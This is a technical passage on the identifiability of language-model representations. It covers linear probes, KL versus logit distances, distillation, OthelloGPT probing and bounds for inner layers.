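The column for the average answer is calculated from the collapse score, Valer and colleagues' entropy-based check for near-constant answers, and does not appear in the paper. A probe that ignores the text does best by always returning the model's average distribution. Its KL divergence is the entropy of that average minus the average entropy of the individual distributions. Dividing this difference by log k, where k is the number of replies, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the collapse score. The divergence is therefore (1 − collapse score) × log k. The values are approximate because the published scores are rounded and may cover a different set of texts from the probe's.

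Llama passes comfortably on all four queries. Compared with always giving the average answer, the probe reduces divergence by about 96% for tense and by roughly three quarters for subjectivity.

Gemma's results are weaker than a comparison with shuffled states suggests. For language, the probe's divergence of 2.19 is far below the shuffled baseline's 6.16, but only slightly below the 2.34 or so that always giving the average answer would achieve. The probe's F1 of 0.62 is still far above the shuffled baseline's 0.13, so it often finds the right language. Its errors can be large, though, because Gemma tends to put nearly all its probability on one reply. If the probe gives that reply a probability of one in a thousand, the text adds about 6.9 to the sum.

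Gemma's answers to the subjectivity query hardly vary (collapse score 0.91), so the query is close to the trivial case. The fitted probe's KL divergence is 0.26, well above the 0.06 for the average answer but below the probe's 0.42 for truthfulness, where Gemma's answers do vary. KL values for different queries are therefore hard to compare without the collapse score.

### Wrong answers and spare dimensions

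On subjectivity, Llama's answers have an F1 of only 0.63 against the human labels, slightly below the 0.64 from always choosing the most common label. The probe's top replies also have an F1 of 0.63 against the labels, but 0.88 against Llama's answers. The probe has learned to predict Llama's answers, including many of the wrong ones.

The large number of coordinates also makes overfitting easy. Valer and colleagues had about 7,300 training sentences for truthfulness, and a flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions can reproduce almost any random yes-or-no labeling of that many points in general position. A perfect fit to the training texts would therefore be no evidence of linearity, and only the fit to held-out texts can provide it. The shuffled baseline does worse than the average answer in all eight rows, presumably because it has fitted coincidences in the training texts. The average answer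 is therefore the stricter baseline, and it needs no training.

Matching the top reply is also much easier than matching the probabilities. Valer and colleagues trained a support vector machine, another kind of linear classifier, only on Llama's most probable replies. For language, its F1 was 0.98, the same as the probe's, but its KL divergence was 0.79, compared with 0.06 for the probe.

They also compared their probe with the LRE, which came close only on truthfulness, where it was slightly worse for Llama and slightly better for Gemma. They conclude that the LRE misses linear relations that their probe detects. This supports the suspicion that a low faithfulness score doesn't rule out a linear map, but the comparison isn't fully controlled because the two methods used different prompts. With the LRE's prompts, Llama was strongly biased toward "False" on subjectivity, and Gemma toward "Arabic"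 and "Swahili" on language.

### Layers and wordings

In Llama, probes for language and tense already had high F1 scores in the early layers, while those for subjectivity and truthfulness improved until the middle layers. The KL divergence was lowest around the middle and often rose again toward the end, without much loss in F1. In Gemma, the KL divergence always rose in the last layers.

Hernandez and colleagues had found a sharper version of this decline. In GPT-J, the LRE for an athlete's sport worked from layer 7 to layer 17 and then quickly lost faithfulness. When they removed the words "plays the sport of", so that the sport came straight after the name, faithfulness kept improving in the later layers. Their explanation is that the late layers discard information about the subject to predict the next word, but keep that information when the next word is the answer.

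Changing the wording of the query had modest effects at the middle layer. Valer and colleagues asked in English, Italian, Spanish and Chinese what language a text was in. Llama's F1 ranged from 0.90 for Italian to 0.98. Gemma's was 0.62 for English, 0.65 for Chinese, and 0.51 for both Italian and Spanish. For truthfulness, they changed the replies from "True" and "False" to "Valid" and "Invalid" or "Yes" and "No", which moved F1 by at most 0.02 in either model. The differences were larger in Gemma's early layers.

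### From the tests to equivalent models

None of these experiments measures exactly the property in Marconato and colleagues' theorem. To get clearer answers, Valer and colleagues put the query in a system prompt before the text and a short cue, such as "Truthfulness:", after it. They warn that the results may not hold for a query that simply follows the text. The change matters less for identifiability, because the log-odds argument is based on comparing the model's outputs after two strings, the text alone and the text with the query, and works equally well if the query comes first.

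Approximate fits can also carry over from one model to another. If two diverse models have the same outputs and the same number of coordinates, every probe on the last layer of one has a counterpart on the last layer of the other that gives the same probabilities. Both models also give the same replies to the query, so a probe with a KL divergence of 0.02 has a counterpart with the same divergence, although training may not find it.

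This reasoning applies only to the last layer, but the results in the table come from layer 16 of 32 in Llama and layer 13 of 26 in Gemma. The LRE also starts from an early or middle layer. The last layer may not do as well as the middle ones. For tense, Valer and colleagues label a plot as showing the final layer and give divergences of 0.02 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma, but the table lists the same values for the middle layers. The label may be a mistake, since they also report that Gemma always gets worse in the last layers.

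Finally, the definition covers every possible text, but the held-out sets contain only 1,600 to 2,000 sentences of at most 250 characters, nearly all of which have a clear answer to the query. These sentences come from the same collections as the training sentences, so a probe could rely on regularities that don't exist elsewhere. Leaving whole regions of the world out of training, as Sakata and colleagues did, would make the test harder. A poor score on that test still wouldn't rule out a linear map that works everywhere, because training on a few thousand similar sentences may fail to find it.

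## Comparing models whose outputs are close but not identical

Two separately trained language models never give exactly the same probabilities, so a theorem about models with identical outputs helps in practice only if a similar result holds for models with similar outputs. Whether it does depends on how one measures similarity. The usual measure, the KL divergence, can be close to zero even when the models' log-odds, which determine the geometry of their representations, differ enormously.

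### What a small KL divergence can hide

The KL divergence, which Valer and colleagues used to compare a probe with a model, can also compare two models p and p′. It is a natural choice because training already minimizes it in effect. If p is the true data distribution, the cross-entropy loss of p′ equals the lowest possible loss plus this divergence.

The divergence weights each token by its probability under p, so improbable tokens contribute little to it. Suppose there are only two tokens, and p gives the second a probability of one in a thousand, while the other model gives it one in a million. The divergence is about 0.006, but the log-odds differ by 6.9. In a diverse model, the embedding is a linear function of d log-odds, and an improbable token can affect it as much as a probable one.

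Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence even though no linear map relates their embeddings. They construct such a pair as follows:

1. Give all unembeddings the same length ρ. Point each text's embedding so that it makes its smallest angle with the unembedding of one token, which is then the most probable next token.
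2. For the second model, permute the unembeddings among the tokens. Move each embedding along with its most probable token, keeping its length and its angle to that token's unembedding.
3. Increase ρ without changing the embeddings. Both models become certain of the same token after every text, so the divergence goes to zero, but the embeddings are no closer to being linearly related.

Four tokens in two dimensions are enough for an example. In the first model, the unembeddings of "easiest", "luckiest", "lucky" and "easy" are (10, 0), (0, 10), (−10, 0) and (0, −10). The second model swaps those of "lucky" and "easy". There are four equally common texts, each with a different most probable next token. In both models, each text's embedding has length 1 and points toward the unembedding of that token.

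| Most probable token | f(x) | f′(x) | Log-odds in the first model ("easiest" : "easy", "luckiest" : "lucky") | The same log-odds in the second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "easiest" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 10, 10 | 20, 0 |
| "luckiest" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| "lucky" | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | −10, −10 | 0, −20 |
| "easy" | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) | −10, −10 | −20, 0 |

Both models give the most probable token a probability of 0.9999, and the KL divergence between them is 0.00045 after every text. But the step from "easy" to "easiest" equals the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in the first model, while the two steps are perpendicular in the second. No change of coordinates could make the second model's steps parallel, because the two log-odds in the last column are not proportional.

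The models also differ in what a linear probe can separate. In the first model, a straight line separates texts whose next word should be a form of "easy" from those whose next word should be a form of "lucky". In the second, each group lies at both ends of its own line and the two lines cross, so no straight line can separate the groups. In both models, a straight line separates texts that call for a superlative from those that call for a base form.

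This is consistent with the all-or-none result. Both models are diverse, so every model with exactly the same outputs as the first has the parallel steps (within N), and no model with exactly the same outputs as the second has them. The outputs of the two families can still be very close in KL divergence.

Researchers often use the *mean canonical correlation*, or mCCA, to measure how close two sets of embeddings are to being linearly related. It pairs directions in one set with directions in the other so that they correlate as strongly as possible, then averages the correlations. A value of 1 means that the sets are linearly related, up to a shift. In the example, one pair of directions correlates perfectly and the other not at all, so the mCCA is 0.5. Nielsen and colleagues simulated a more thorough permutation. As ρ rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the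 mCCA never exceeded 0.001.

Their theorem shows that such pairs exist, but not how often training produces them. To get some evidence on this, they trained classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Two training runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the mCCA between them was only 0.55. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one model and between automobiles and horses in the other.

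This looks like the permutation in the proof, but the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, nearly as large as the loss. The experiment therefore shows that equally good models can arrange their classes differently, but not that training leads to different arrangements when the outputs are nearly equal. The representations also had only two dimensions, so the ten clusters had to share a circle, a constraint that language models with thousands of dimensions don't have.

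### Distances that count every token

A small distance between two models' outputs can guarantee similar embeddings only if the distance accounts for improbable tokens. The 2025 paper proposes the *log-likelihood variance distance*. For each token, one divides each model's log-probabilities by the standard deviation of that model's log-odds for the token across texts. One then measures how much the difference between the two results varies across texts. A similar calculation exchanges the roles of texts and tokens. The distance is essentially the largest value from either calculation, so a single rare token can determine it.

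If this distance is at most ε, then a 0-to-1 measure of dissimilarity between the models' representations is at most 2dε. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a form of near-identifiability and proves a related result for inner layers.

The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2d). For the CIFAR-10 models, this threshold is 0.25, but their actual distance was about 1.55. With 4,096 dimensions, ε would have to be below about 0.00012.

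The distance can be useful even when the bound is not. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 small networks at each of five widths on artificial data and kept those with over 90% accuracy. Wider networks were closer to one another in this distance and had more similar representations.

In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen and colleagues use a simpler measure. From each log-probability, subtract the average log-probability over the whole vocabulary after the same text. Call the result u_y(x) in one model and u′_y(x) in the other. The *logit distance* D is given by

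D² = average over texts x of Σ_y (u_y(x) − u′_y(x))².

Every token has the same weight in D. D² also equals the sum of the squared differences between the models' log-odds over all ordered pairs of tokens, divided by twice the vocabulary size. In the four-token example, D² is 200, so D is about 14. If ρ increases further, D grows while the KL divergence shrinks.

For two models with d-dimensional representations, they prove that

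mCCA ≥ 1 − D² / (dμ),

both for the embeddings and for the unembeddings. The logits of a d-dimensional model vary along at most d independent directions, and μ is their variance along the direction where they vary least. It must be positive. In the example, μ is 100, so the bound is 1 − 200/(2 × 100) = 0. This is true but useless, since the actual value is 0.5.

Suppose two models have 100,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, and their centered logits typically differ by 0.1. Then D² is 1,000. The bound is 0.9 if μ is 2.4, but it is uninformative if μ is below 0.24. A model that barely uses one of its dimensions has a tiny μ, which makes the bound useless even if the two models agree well in all other directions.

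The mCCA also can't detect every difference. If one doubles every unembedding and leaves the embeddings alone, it stays at 1 although the probabilities change. The 2026 paper therefore defines a *representation error* based on the matrix A that relates the embeddings of models with identical outputs. When the outputs differ, A depends on which reference token and d other tokens one uses to compute it. The representation error is the root-mean-square distance between f(x) and A f′(x), taken over all texts and all choices of these tokens. It is zero exactly when D is zero, and

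representation error ≤ √(2d / (V − 1)) · D / σ,

where V is the vocabulary size. Each choice of tokens gives a d × d matrix of unembedding differences, and σ is the smallest singular value of any of these matrices. It shows how close the worst choice comes to being linearly dependent.

With 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 tokens, the square root is only about 0.29, so σ is the likely problem. The bound requires every possible choice of tokens to give independent differences, and just two tokens with nearly equal unembeddings make σ tiny.

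One can also bound D by the KL divergence if both models give every token a probability of at least τ after every text, with τ below one third:

2 KL ≤ D² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) · KL.

The left inequality holds without this condition, so a small logit distance always implies a small KL divergence. The right inequality is too weak to be very useful. With 100,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/100,000, so the factor multiplying the KL divergence is at least 53 million. To guarantee that D is below 1, the divergence would have to be below about 0.00000002. Nielsen and colleagues show that the factor 1/τ is unavoidable, apart from logarithmic terms.

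### What survives distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. It is a good test because developers usually train the student by minimizing the KL divergence. In the 2026 paper, Nielsen and colleagues compared minimizing the KL divergence with minimizing squared or absolute differences between logits. They trained five teachers on each of three datasets and, for each teacher, five students of each kind.

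The first dataset was artificial, with seven classes and two-dimensional representations. The second was CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, with 50-dimensional representations. The third, SUB, contains synthetic images of birds in 33 classes, each with one of 33 attributes such as the color of the crest. Its teachers had ten-dimensional representations and learned to make both classes and attributes linearly readable. *Attribute accuracy* below is the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts the attribute from the embedding.

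| Dataset and student's training | Class accuracy | mCCA with teacher | Representation error | Attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, KL | 0.999 | 0.58 | 49.5 | – |
| Artificial, absolute logit differences | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.44 | – |
| Artificial, squared logit differences | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.20 | – |
| CIFAR-100, KL | 0.48 | 0.52 | 87.6 | – |
| CIFAR-100, absolute logit differences | 0.49 | 0.77 | 4.56 | – |
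| CIFAR-100, squared logit differences | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.66 | – |
| SUB, KL | 0.93 | 0.42 | 3,100 | 0.06 |
| SUB, absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.99 | 10.0 | 0.75 |
| SUB, squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.6 | 0.72 |

The representation error depends on the scale of the teacher's embeddings, so it is comparable only within a dataset.

The most striking results are for SUB, where the teachers had a class accuracy of 0.91 and an attribute accuracy of 0.92. Students trained with KL matched the teachers' class accuracy but scored barely above chance (0.03) on attributes. Students trained on logits kept most of the attribute information. Presumably much of this information lies in the small probabilities that a teacher gives to the wrong classes. As the student's dimension increased from two to ten, the KL students soon reached the teacher's class accuracy but did poorly on attributes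 throughout.

However, this experiment does not cleanly compare the two measures of closeness. On the artificial data and SUB, the students trained on logits also had a lower KL divergence from their teachers than the students trained to minimize it. These KL-trained students could therefore have come closer to their teachers, even by that measure. Comparing students with equally small divergences would isolate the effect better. The experiments do not yet include language models.

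A theorem in the same paper bounds the error in transferring a linear probe from one model to another. Suppose a probe on the first model's embeddings gives exact probabilities for some attribute, and its weights are combinations of the centered unembeddings, with coefficients in a matrix C. Then some probe on the second model's embeddings matches those probabilities to within a KL divergence of ½‖C‖²D², where ‖C‖ is the largest factor by which C can stretch a vector. The guarantee is therefore weaker for probes that need large coefficients. A relational probe also requires comparing the models' replies after the query, because the second model may answer differently.

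### What to check before transferring a finding

Nielsen and colleagues expect a small logit distance to preserve parallel differences and relational linearity too, but leave the analysis to future work. For parallel differences, a short calculation already gives a useful test. Suppose the log-odds of two pairs of tokens satisfy ℓ₁ = βℓ₂ after every text in one model. In the other, they are ℓ₁ + δ₁ and ℓ₂ + δ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the discrepancies between the models. Then

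(ℓ₁ + δ₁) − β(ℓ₂ + δ₂) = δ₁ − βδ₂.

The second model therefore violates the equation by at most |δ₁| + |β||δ₂|. If the discrepancies are small compared with the log-odds, the property approximately holds in the second model. In the example with "easy" and "lucky", the discrepancies are as large as the log-odds, and the property fails.

Relational linearity is also an equation between log-odds, so the same reasoning applies, with each discrepancy multiplied by its coefficient in the equation. Small discrepancies can become large errors if the coefficients are large, which can happen when the chosen tokens have nearly linearly dependent unembedding differences.

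The most relevant measure is the discrepancy between the models in the log-odds that the property uses, computed on the texts the claim is meant to cover, both with and without the query if there is one. It is better to look at the largest discrepancies as well as the average, since a property that is supposed to hold for all texts can fail on a few of them.

If it is unclear which log-odds matter, the logit distance is the safer general measure, and one should compare it with how much the logits vary. It can be too strict, because it gives full weight to rare tokens whose probabilities may be mostly noise. It also requires the log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary, so it can't be computed from an interface that returns only the most probable tokens.

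A linear property found in one model may not hold in another, even if the two models have similar accuracy or loss, or a small KL divergence between their outputs. A researcher with access to the second model's embeddings should test for the property there directly.

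## Extending the check to inner layers

Researchers mostly probe and steer middle layers, where both methods tend to work best. Lee and colleagues cite studies of sentiment, political perspective, truthfulness and other features whose results peak near the middle of the network, in one case at layer 15 of 28. The all-or-none theorems don't extend to these layers without further assumptions, because the later layers compute a nonlinear function that can undo nonlinear changes to an inner layer's representations.

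### A change that the next layer undoes

Write h(x) for the vector at some inner layer and k for everything the network computes from it afterwards, so that f(x) = k(h(x)). (In a transformer, k also reads the inner vectors at earlier positions. The argument still works if we change the vectors at all positions in the same way.) Take any invertible function φ and define

h′(x) = φ(h(x)) and k′(v) = k(φ⁻¹(v)).

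Then k′(h′(x)) = k(h(x)) = f(x), so the new model has the same final embeddings and probabilities as the old one but different inner vectors. At the last layer, only a dot product follows, so a matrix must be able to undo any change that affects the scores. At an inner layer, φ can also be nonlinear.

For example, let the inner layer have two coordinates and let φ(a, b) = (a, b + |a|). The inverse subtracts |a| again.

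| Text | In English? | h(x) | h′(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | No | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| x₂ | Yes | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| x₃ | No | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

In the first model, a linear probe can pick out the English text, because its vector is the only one with a second coordinate above 0.5. In the second model, the three vectors lie on a line with the English text in the middle, so no linear probe can separate it from the others. The change has also created a new linear property, since the steps from x₁ to x₂ and from x₂ to x₃ are now equal.

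A transformer could make this change with standard parts. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, and two neurons can compute |a| as max(a, 0) + max(−a, 0). We can insert one layer that adds |a| to the second coordinate and another that subtracts it. The larger network computes exactly the same outputs, apart from the normalization steps in real transformers, which complicate the arithmetic. A researcher who probes between the two new layers will find h′. There is no obvious reason training would produce such a pair of layers, but we can't rule it out from the outputs.

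### Black and white, or mine and yours

A small transformer trained on the board game Othello shows how a nonlinear recoding can mislead a researcher. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that lie between the new disc and another of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network, OthelloGPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received lists of moves without the board or rules, yet its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

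They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate above 20% at every layer, while probes with a hidden layer got it down to 1.7%. They concluded that OthelloGPT represents the board nonlinearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network with different labels. These labels marked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table gives their probes' accuracy at three layers, with layers numbered from 0.

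| Probe | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 96.3% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 98.3% | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common color for each square and move number gives 61.8%.

To see why the labels matter, let m be 1 for my discs and −1 for yours, and let s be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The product sm is then 1 for black discs and −1 for white ones. If the network stores each disc as the point (m, s), black discs lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs lie at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A vertical line separates mine from yours, but no straight line separates black from white. A linear probe for color should still work well if it is limited to positions where black is to move, because "black" and "mine" are then the same label. Much of the color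 probe's 75% probably comes from the empty squares, which are the same under both labelings.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these directions. In 1,000 positions, they added a probe's vector at the inner layers to change the owner of one disc, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Adding the vector reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly below the 0.12 with Li and colleagues' more complicated method.

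Both labelings describe the same board, so whether a concept is linear depends on how we define it. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron that holds the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and squared distance may be the more natural quantity for computing gravity. However, any weighted sum of a network's coordinates is linear if we define the feature as that sum, so a claim of linearity is informative only if we can define the feature without referring to the network's vectors, as the rules of Othello let us do for "mine" and "yours".

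The relative labeling suits the task because swapping all the colors and the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged. But the outputs don't determine whether an inner layer uses it. On the four corners, replacing (m, s) with (sm, s) twice restores the original pair, so an equivalent network could switch from ownership to color at one layer and back at the next. Between those layers, a linear probe for color would succeed and one for ownership would fail.

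Trained networks do seem to favor ownership. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) repeated the layer-by-layer test, with accuracies from 90.8% to 99.5%, and found that the linear probe works even for a network with one layer. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), that work also found that the representation grows stronger with depth. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) goes beyond separate probes for each square and finds structure in how the network combines squares with colors. *MetaOthello* (2026) studies transformers that learn several versions of the game, in which the same moves can lead to different boards. It suggests that the recurrence of this linear geometry across games, architectures and sizes reflects something general about how sequence models track hidden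 states. That would be a fact about trained networks that doesn't follow from equal outputs alone.

### Limiting how much the later layers distort distances

To prove anything about inner layers, we have to restrict k. Nelson and colleagues do this by limiting how much it can stretch or shrink distances. They distinguish two kinds of identifiability:

- A representation is *statistically identifiable* if all parameter settings that minimize the expected loss give the same representation, up to a chosen group of transformations.
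- It is *structurally identifiable* if it also matches the hidden variables that generated the data, up to such a transformation.

The second property, recovering the true variables, is stronger because training runs can agree with one another without recovering them. *Near-identifiability* allows an error of at most ε for essentially every input.

The limit on distortion is a *bi-Lipschitz* condition. A function k is locally (1 + L)-bi-Lipschitz if, for all nearby points u and v,

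‖u − v‖ / (1 + L) ≤ ‖k(u) − k(v)‖ ≤ (1 + L) ‖u − v‖.

If L is zero, k preserves these distances exactly. The layer that subtracts |a| in the first example can change distances by a factor of 1.62, so its L is 0.62. If L were limited to 0.01, such a layer could subtract only about 0.02|a|. The second coordinates of x₁ and x₃ in h′ would then be 0.02 instead of 1, and a linear probe could still pick out the English text.

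The theorem on inner layers assumes that the outputs are identifiable and that, after training, the later layers are smooth and bi-Lipschitz with constant 1 + L. They must also never send two different inner vectors to the same output. Finally, the inner vectors must fill a convex region, one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The inner representation is then nearly identifiable up to a *rigid transformation*, which is a combination of rotations, reflections and shifts, with

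ε = c_D √(2L + L²) Δ.

Here Δ is the largest distance between two inner vectors, and c_D depends only on the number of dimensions D.

The proof maps an inner vector of one model forward to the output, then backward through the later layers of the other model. Each step changes distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so both together change them by a factor of at most (1 + L)² = 1 + 2L + L². By an existing theorem in geometry, a map that nearly preserves distances is close to a rigid map, which preserves them exactly.

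A small ε would be a strong result, because rigid transformations preserve angles and distances as well as linear properties. But the bound is very loose. In three dimensions, c_D is about 18.8, so ε is smaller than Δ, the width of the whole set of vectors, only if L is below about 0.0014. c_D also grows with the dimension, which is in the thousands for language models.

Particular changes can be easier to rule out. Switching between ownership and color in the Othello example changes some distances between the four corners by a factor of 1.41. If the later layers of both models changed every distance by a factor of less than 1.19, the two models couldn't differ in this way. (This assumes that m and s have the same scale.)

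The other assumptions are also doubtful for language models. Hernandez and colleagues suggested that late layers discard information about the subject of a sentence, in which case different inner vectors could lead to nearly the same output. Features with a few separate values, such as the owner of a disc, may leave gaps between clusters of vectors, in which case the region wouldn't be convex. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the bi-Lipschitz condition is hard to test, but they argue that common training techniques, such as weight decay and residual connections, push networks toward it.

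Applying the theorem to next-token predictors raises a further problem. Nelson and colleagues treat the final embedding as the identified output, but the proof needs exactly equal outputs, and the final embedding is identifiable only up to an invertible matrix. If k left its input unchanged, L would be zero and the theorem would make the final embeddings of equivalent models equal up to a rigid transformation. The matrix swap shows this is false. We could use the log-odds as the output instead, but L would then have to include the distortion caused by the unembeddings. Alternatively, we could accept a weaker result, in which inner vectors are approximately related by an invertible matrix and a shift. That would be enough to transfer many linear probes but not angles.

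### Experiments on near-identifiability

Nelson and colleagues first tested the theorem on autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a short code and then reconstruct it. They trained pairs of autoencoders with two-dimensional codes on images of handwritten digits, and varied how much the decoder could distort distances. After they excluded 11 of 60 runs for poor reconstruction, pairs with less distortion had codes that matched better after a rigid transformation, and the error approached zero. The intermediate settings are better evidence than the extreme one, where the networks were linear and their layers preserved lengths, so one would expect the codes to match up to a rotation even without the theorem.

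They also compared pairs of existing models with the same kind of architecture and training data. The table gives the average distance between matched vectors after the best transformation of each kind, as a fraction of the largest distance between any two vectors.

| Pair | Reordering and sign changes | Rigid transformation and scaling | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M language models | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
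| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18 image classifiers | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

The Pythia comparison uses the vectors just before the output matrix, so it tests the older last-layer theorem and not the new one. The transformations were also fitted and scored on the same data. An error of 0.131 is hard to judge without a comparison to unrelated vectors, because a few outliers can make the largest distance much greater than a typical one. For the masked autoencoders, the error of the rigid transformation was two to three times that of the linear map, so these pairs differ by much more than a rotation and a change of scale.

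Independent component analysis (ICA) can remove some of the remaining freedom by rotating the coordinates to make them as statistically independent as possible. Nelson and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, this leaves only the order and signs of the coordinates undetermined, up to a small error. ICA achieved 25% of the improvement that the best rigid transformation gave over reordering and sign changes for Pythia, and 59% and 38% for the masked autoencoders.

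The structural result needs stronger assumptions. The true variables must be independent and non-Gaussian, the process that turns them into data must also be bi-Lipschitz, and the model must reconstruct its input perfectly. On four image datasets with known variables, ICA raised an autoencoder's average modularity from 0.39 to 0.65. Modularity measures how close each coordinate comes to encoding only one variable. Next-token predictors don't reconstruct their input, so this theorem gives no reason to think that their inner directions match the true variables behind a text.

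### Interpreting a direction from a middle layer

A direction found at a middle layer is evidence about one network, at that layer, for one definition of the feature and one distribution of texts. Lee and colleagues propose that every claim of linear representation name all four. They also separate the claim that a representation contains a feature from the claim that the network uses it. A probe can support the first, but the second requires an intervention, such as the changes to the Othello board. Neither claim depends on identifiability if it concerns only the network tested.

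To support a claim about equivalent models, it helps to test the same feature at the last layer. If a linear probe with weights in M succeeds there, every equivalent model has such a probe on its final embeddings. Because each model computes its final embedding from its inner vectors, those vectors, taken over all positions, must also contain the information. They may contain it in a nonlinear form, so only direct tests can show whether the middle layers of other models also have a linear direction for the feature. Models from several training runs with different random seeds are good ones to test first.

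When a linear probe fails, it is worth training separate probes for different contexts before concluding that the representation is nonlinear. In Othello, separate color probes for odd and even moves would have been nearly as accurate as the ownership probe, and their opposite weights would have suggested that the missing variable was which player's turn it was.

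## How much of the prevalence identifiability explains

Marconato and colleagues offer identifiability as a possible explanation for why researchers find linear properties in so many language models. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Models trained on the same text approach the same next-token distribution.
2. All models with the same distribution share certain linear properties.
3. At least one of these models has such a property.

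If all three premises hold, every model trained on that text has the property, at least approximately. The theorems establish the second premise, and tests on individual models give some support to the third. The first premise, which is about training, is the least well supported.

### Do trained models approach the same distribution?

Two models would reach the same distribution if both could represent the true distribution of text and training found the best possible solution for each. Nelson and colleagues call this ideal "perfect optimization" on infinite data.

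Capacity depends on d, because the table of log-odds can't have a rank above d. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) notes that this limits which distributions a model can express. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) measured the rank for six open models. They ran each model on more than d random prompts, stacked the scores for all tokens into a matrix, and computed its singular values. Apart from rounding errors, the singular values beyond the rank are zero, so the position of the sharpest drop gives the rank.

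| Model | Coordinates | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

The measurements are uncertain by one or two, and the rank of the raw scores can exceed that of the log-odds by at most one. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) reports a similar drop right after d even when one knows only a model's ranking of the tokens.

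Distribution-equivalent models must have the same effective complexity. LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 65B share a vocabulary, but their effective complexities are very different, so they can't be distribution-equivalent. A linear property that appears in both therefore needs an explanation beyond identifiability.

Even models of the same width can have different distributions at their best possible loss if the width is too small. Suppose there are three texts and three tokens. Each text has its own token, which follows it with probability 0.8, and the other two tokens have probability 0.1 each. The true table of log-odds has rank 2, but the model has only one coordinate, so the three unembeddings are points on a line. The middle token can never be the single most probable one, because f(x)·g(y) is always largest at one end of the line. The best such a model can do is to give the right token a probability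 of about 0.75 after two of the texts, and to give every token one third after the text whose token is in the middle. Any of the three tokens can take the middle position at the same loss. Three training runs could therefore all find a global optimum and end up with three different distributions. (This example is a constructed one and shows only that such ties are possible.)

Text that never occurs causes two more problems. First, the training objective averages only over texts that occur, so even perfect training doesn't determine a model's predictions after other texts, but relational linearity has to hold for every text. Second, if some token never follows a text that occurs, no optimum exists, because lowering that token's probability always improves the loss a little. Its log-odds can therefore keep falling indefinitely, and how far they fall depends on the details of training.

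Finally, researchers find linear properties in models with different vocabularies and training data, such as Llama and Gemma, which Valer and colleagues tested. The first premise does not cover such pairs.

*Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability* (Nielsen, Gresele and Dittadi, 2024) concludes that identifiability gives a "partial explanation", because separately trained models rarely agree exactly and a low loss doesn't guarantee similar representations. This explanation is most plausible for models that share an architecture, width, vocabulary and training data, and differ only in their random seeds.

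### Why a property recurs, and why any model has it

Suppose ten equivalent models all linearly represent the query "is the capital of". The theorem reduces these ten facts to one that needs explaining, because relational linearity is an equation between log-odds and the ten models have the same log-odds. Testing the other nine models therefore adds no evidence to testing the first.

The theorem does not explain why the distribution satisfies the equation, since its "all or none" conclusion would also hold if none of the ten models had the property. Marconato and colleagues treat the origin of linear properties as a separate question from their ubiquity, and take no position on the origin.

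For models with different distributions, the two questions are harder to separate. LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 65B belong to different equivalence classes, and the theorem allows every model in one class to have a property and every model in the other to lack it. If both classes have it, the reason must be something they share, such as regularities in the text or a tendency of training. A good explanation of where the property comes from would therefore also explain much of why it recurs, and identifiability would add only that the models within each class either all have it or all lack it.

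### Are only shared properties widespread?

Marconato and colleagues also consider the reverse hypothesis, that the only properties researchers observe everywhere are those that all equivalent models must share. A single widespread property that equivalent models need not share would refute this hypothesis, and they suggest that parallelism may be such a property.

Their evidence comes from plots of the first two principal components, where the steps between related words are often visibly parallel, although large differences outside N could hide this pattern.

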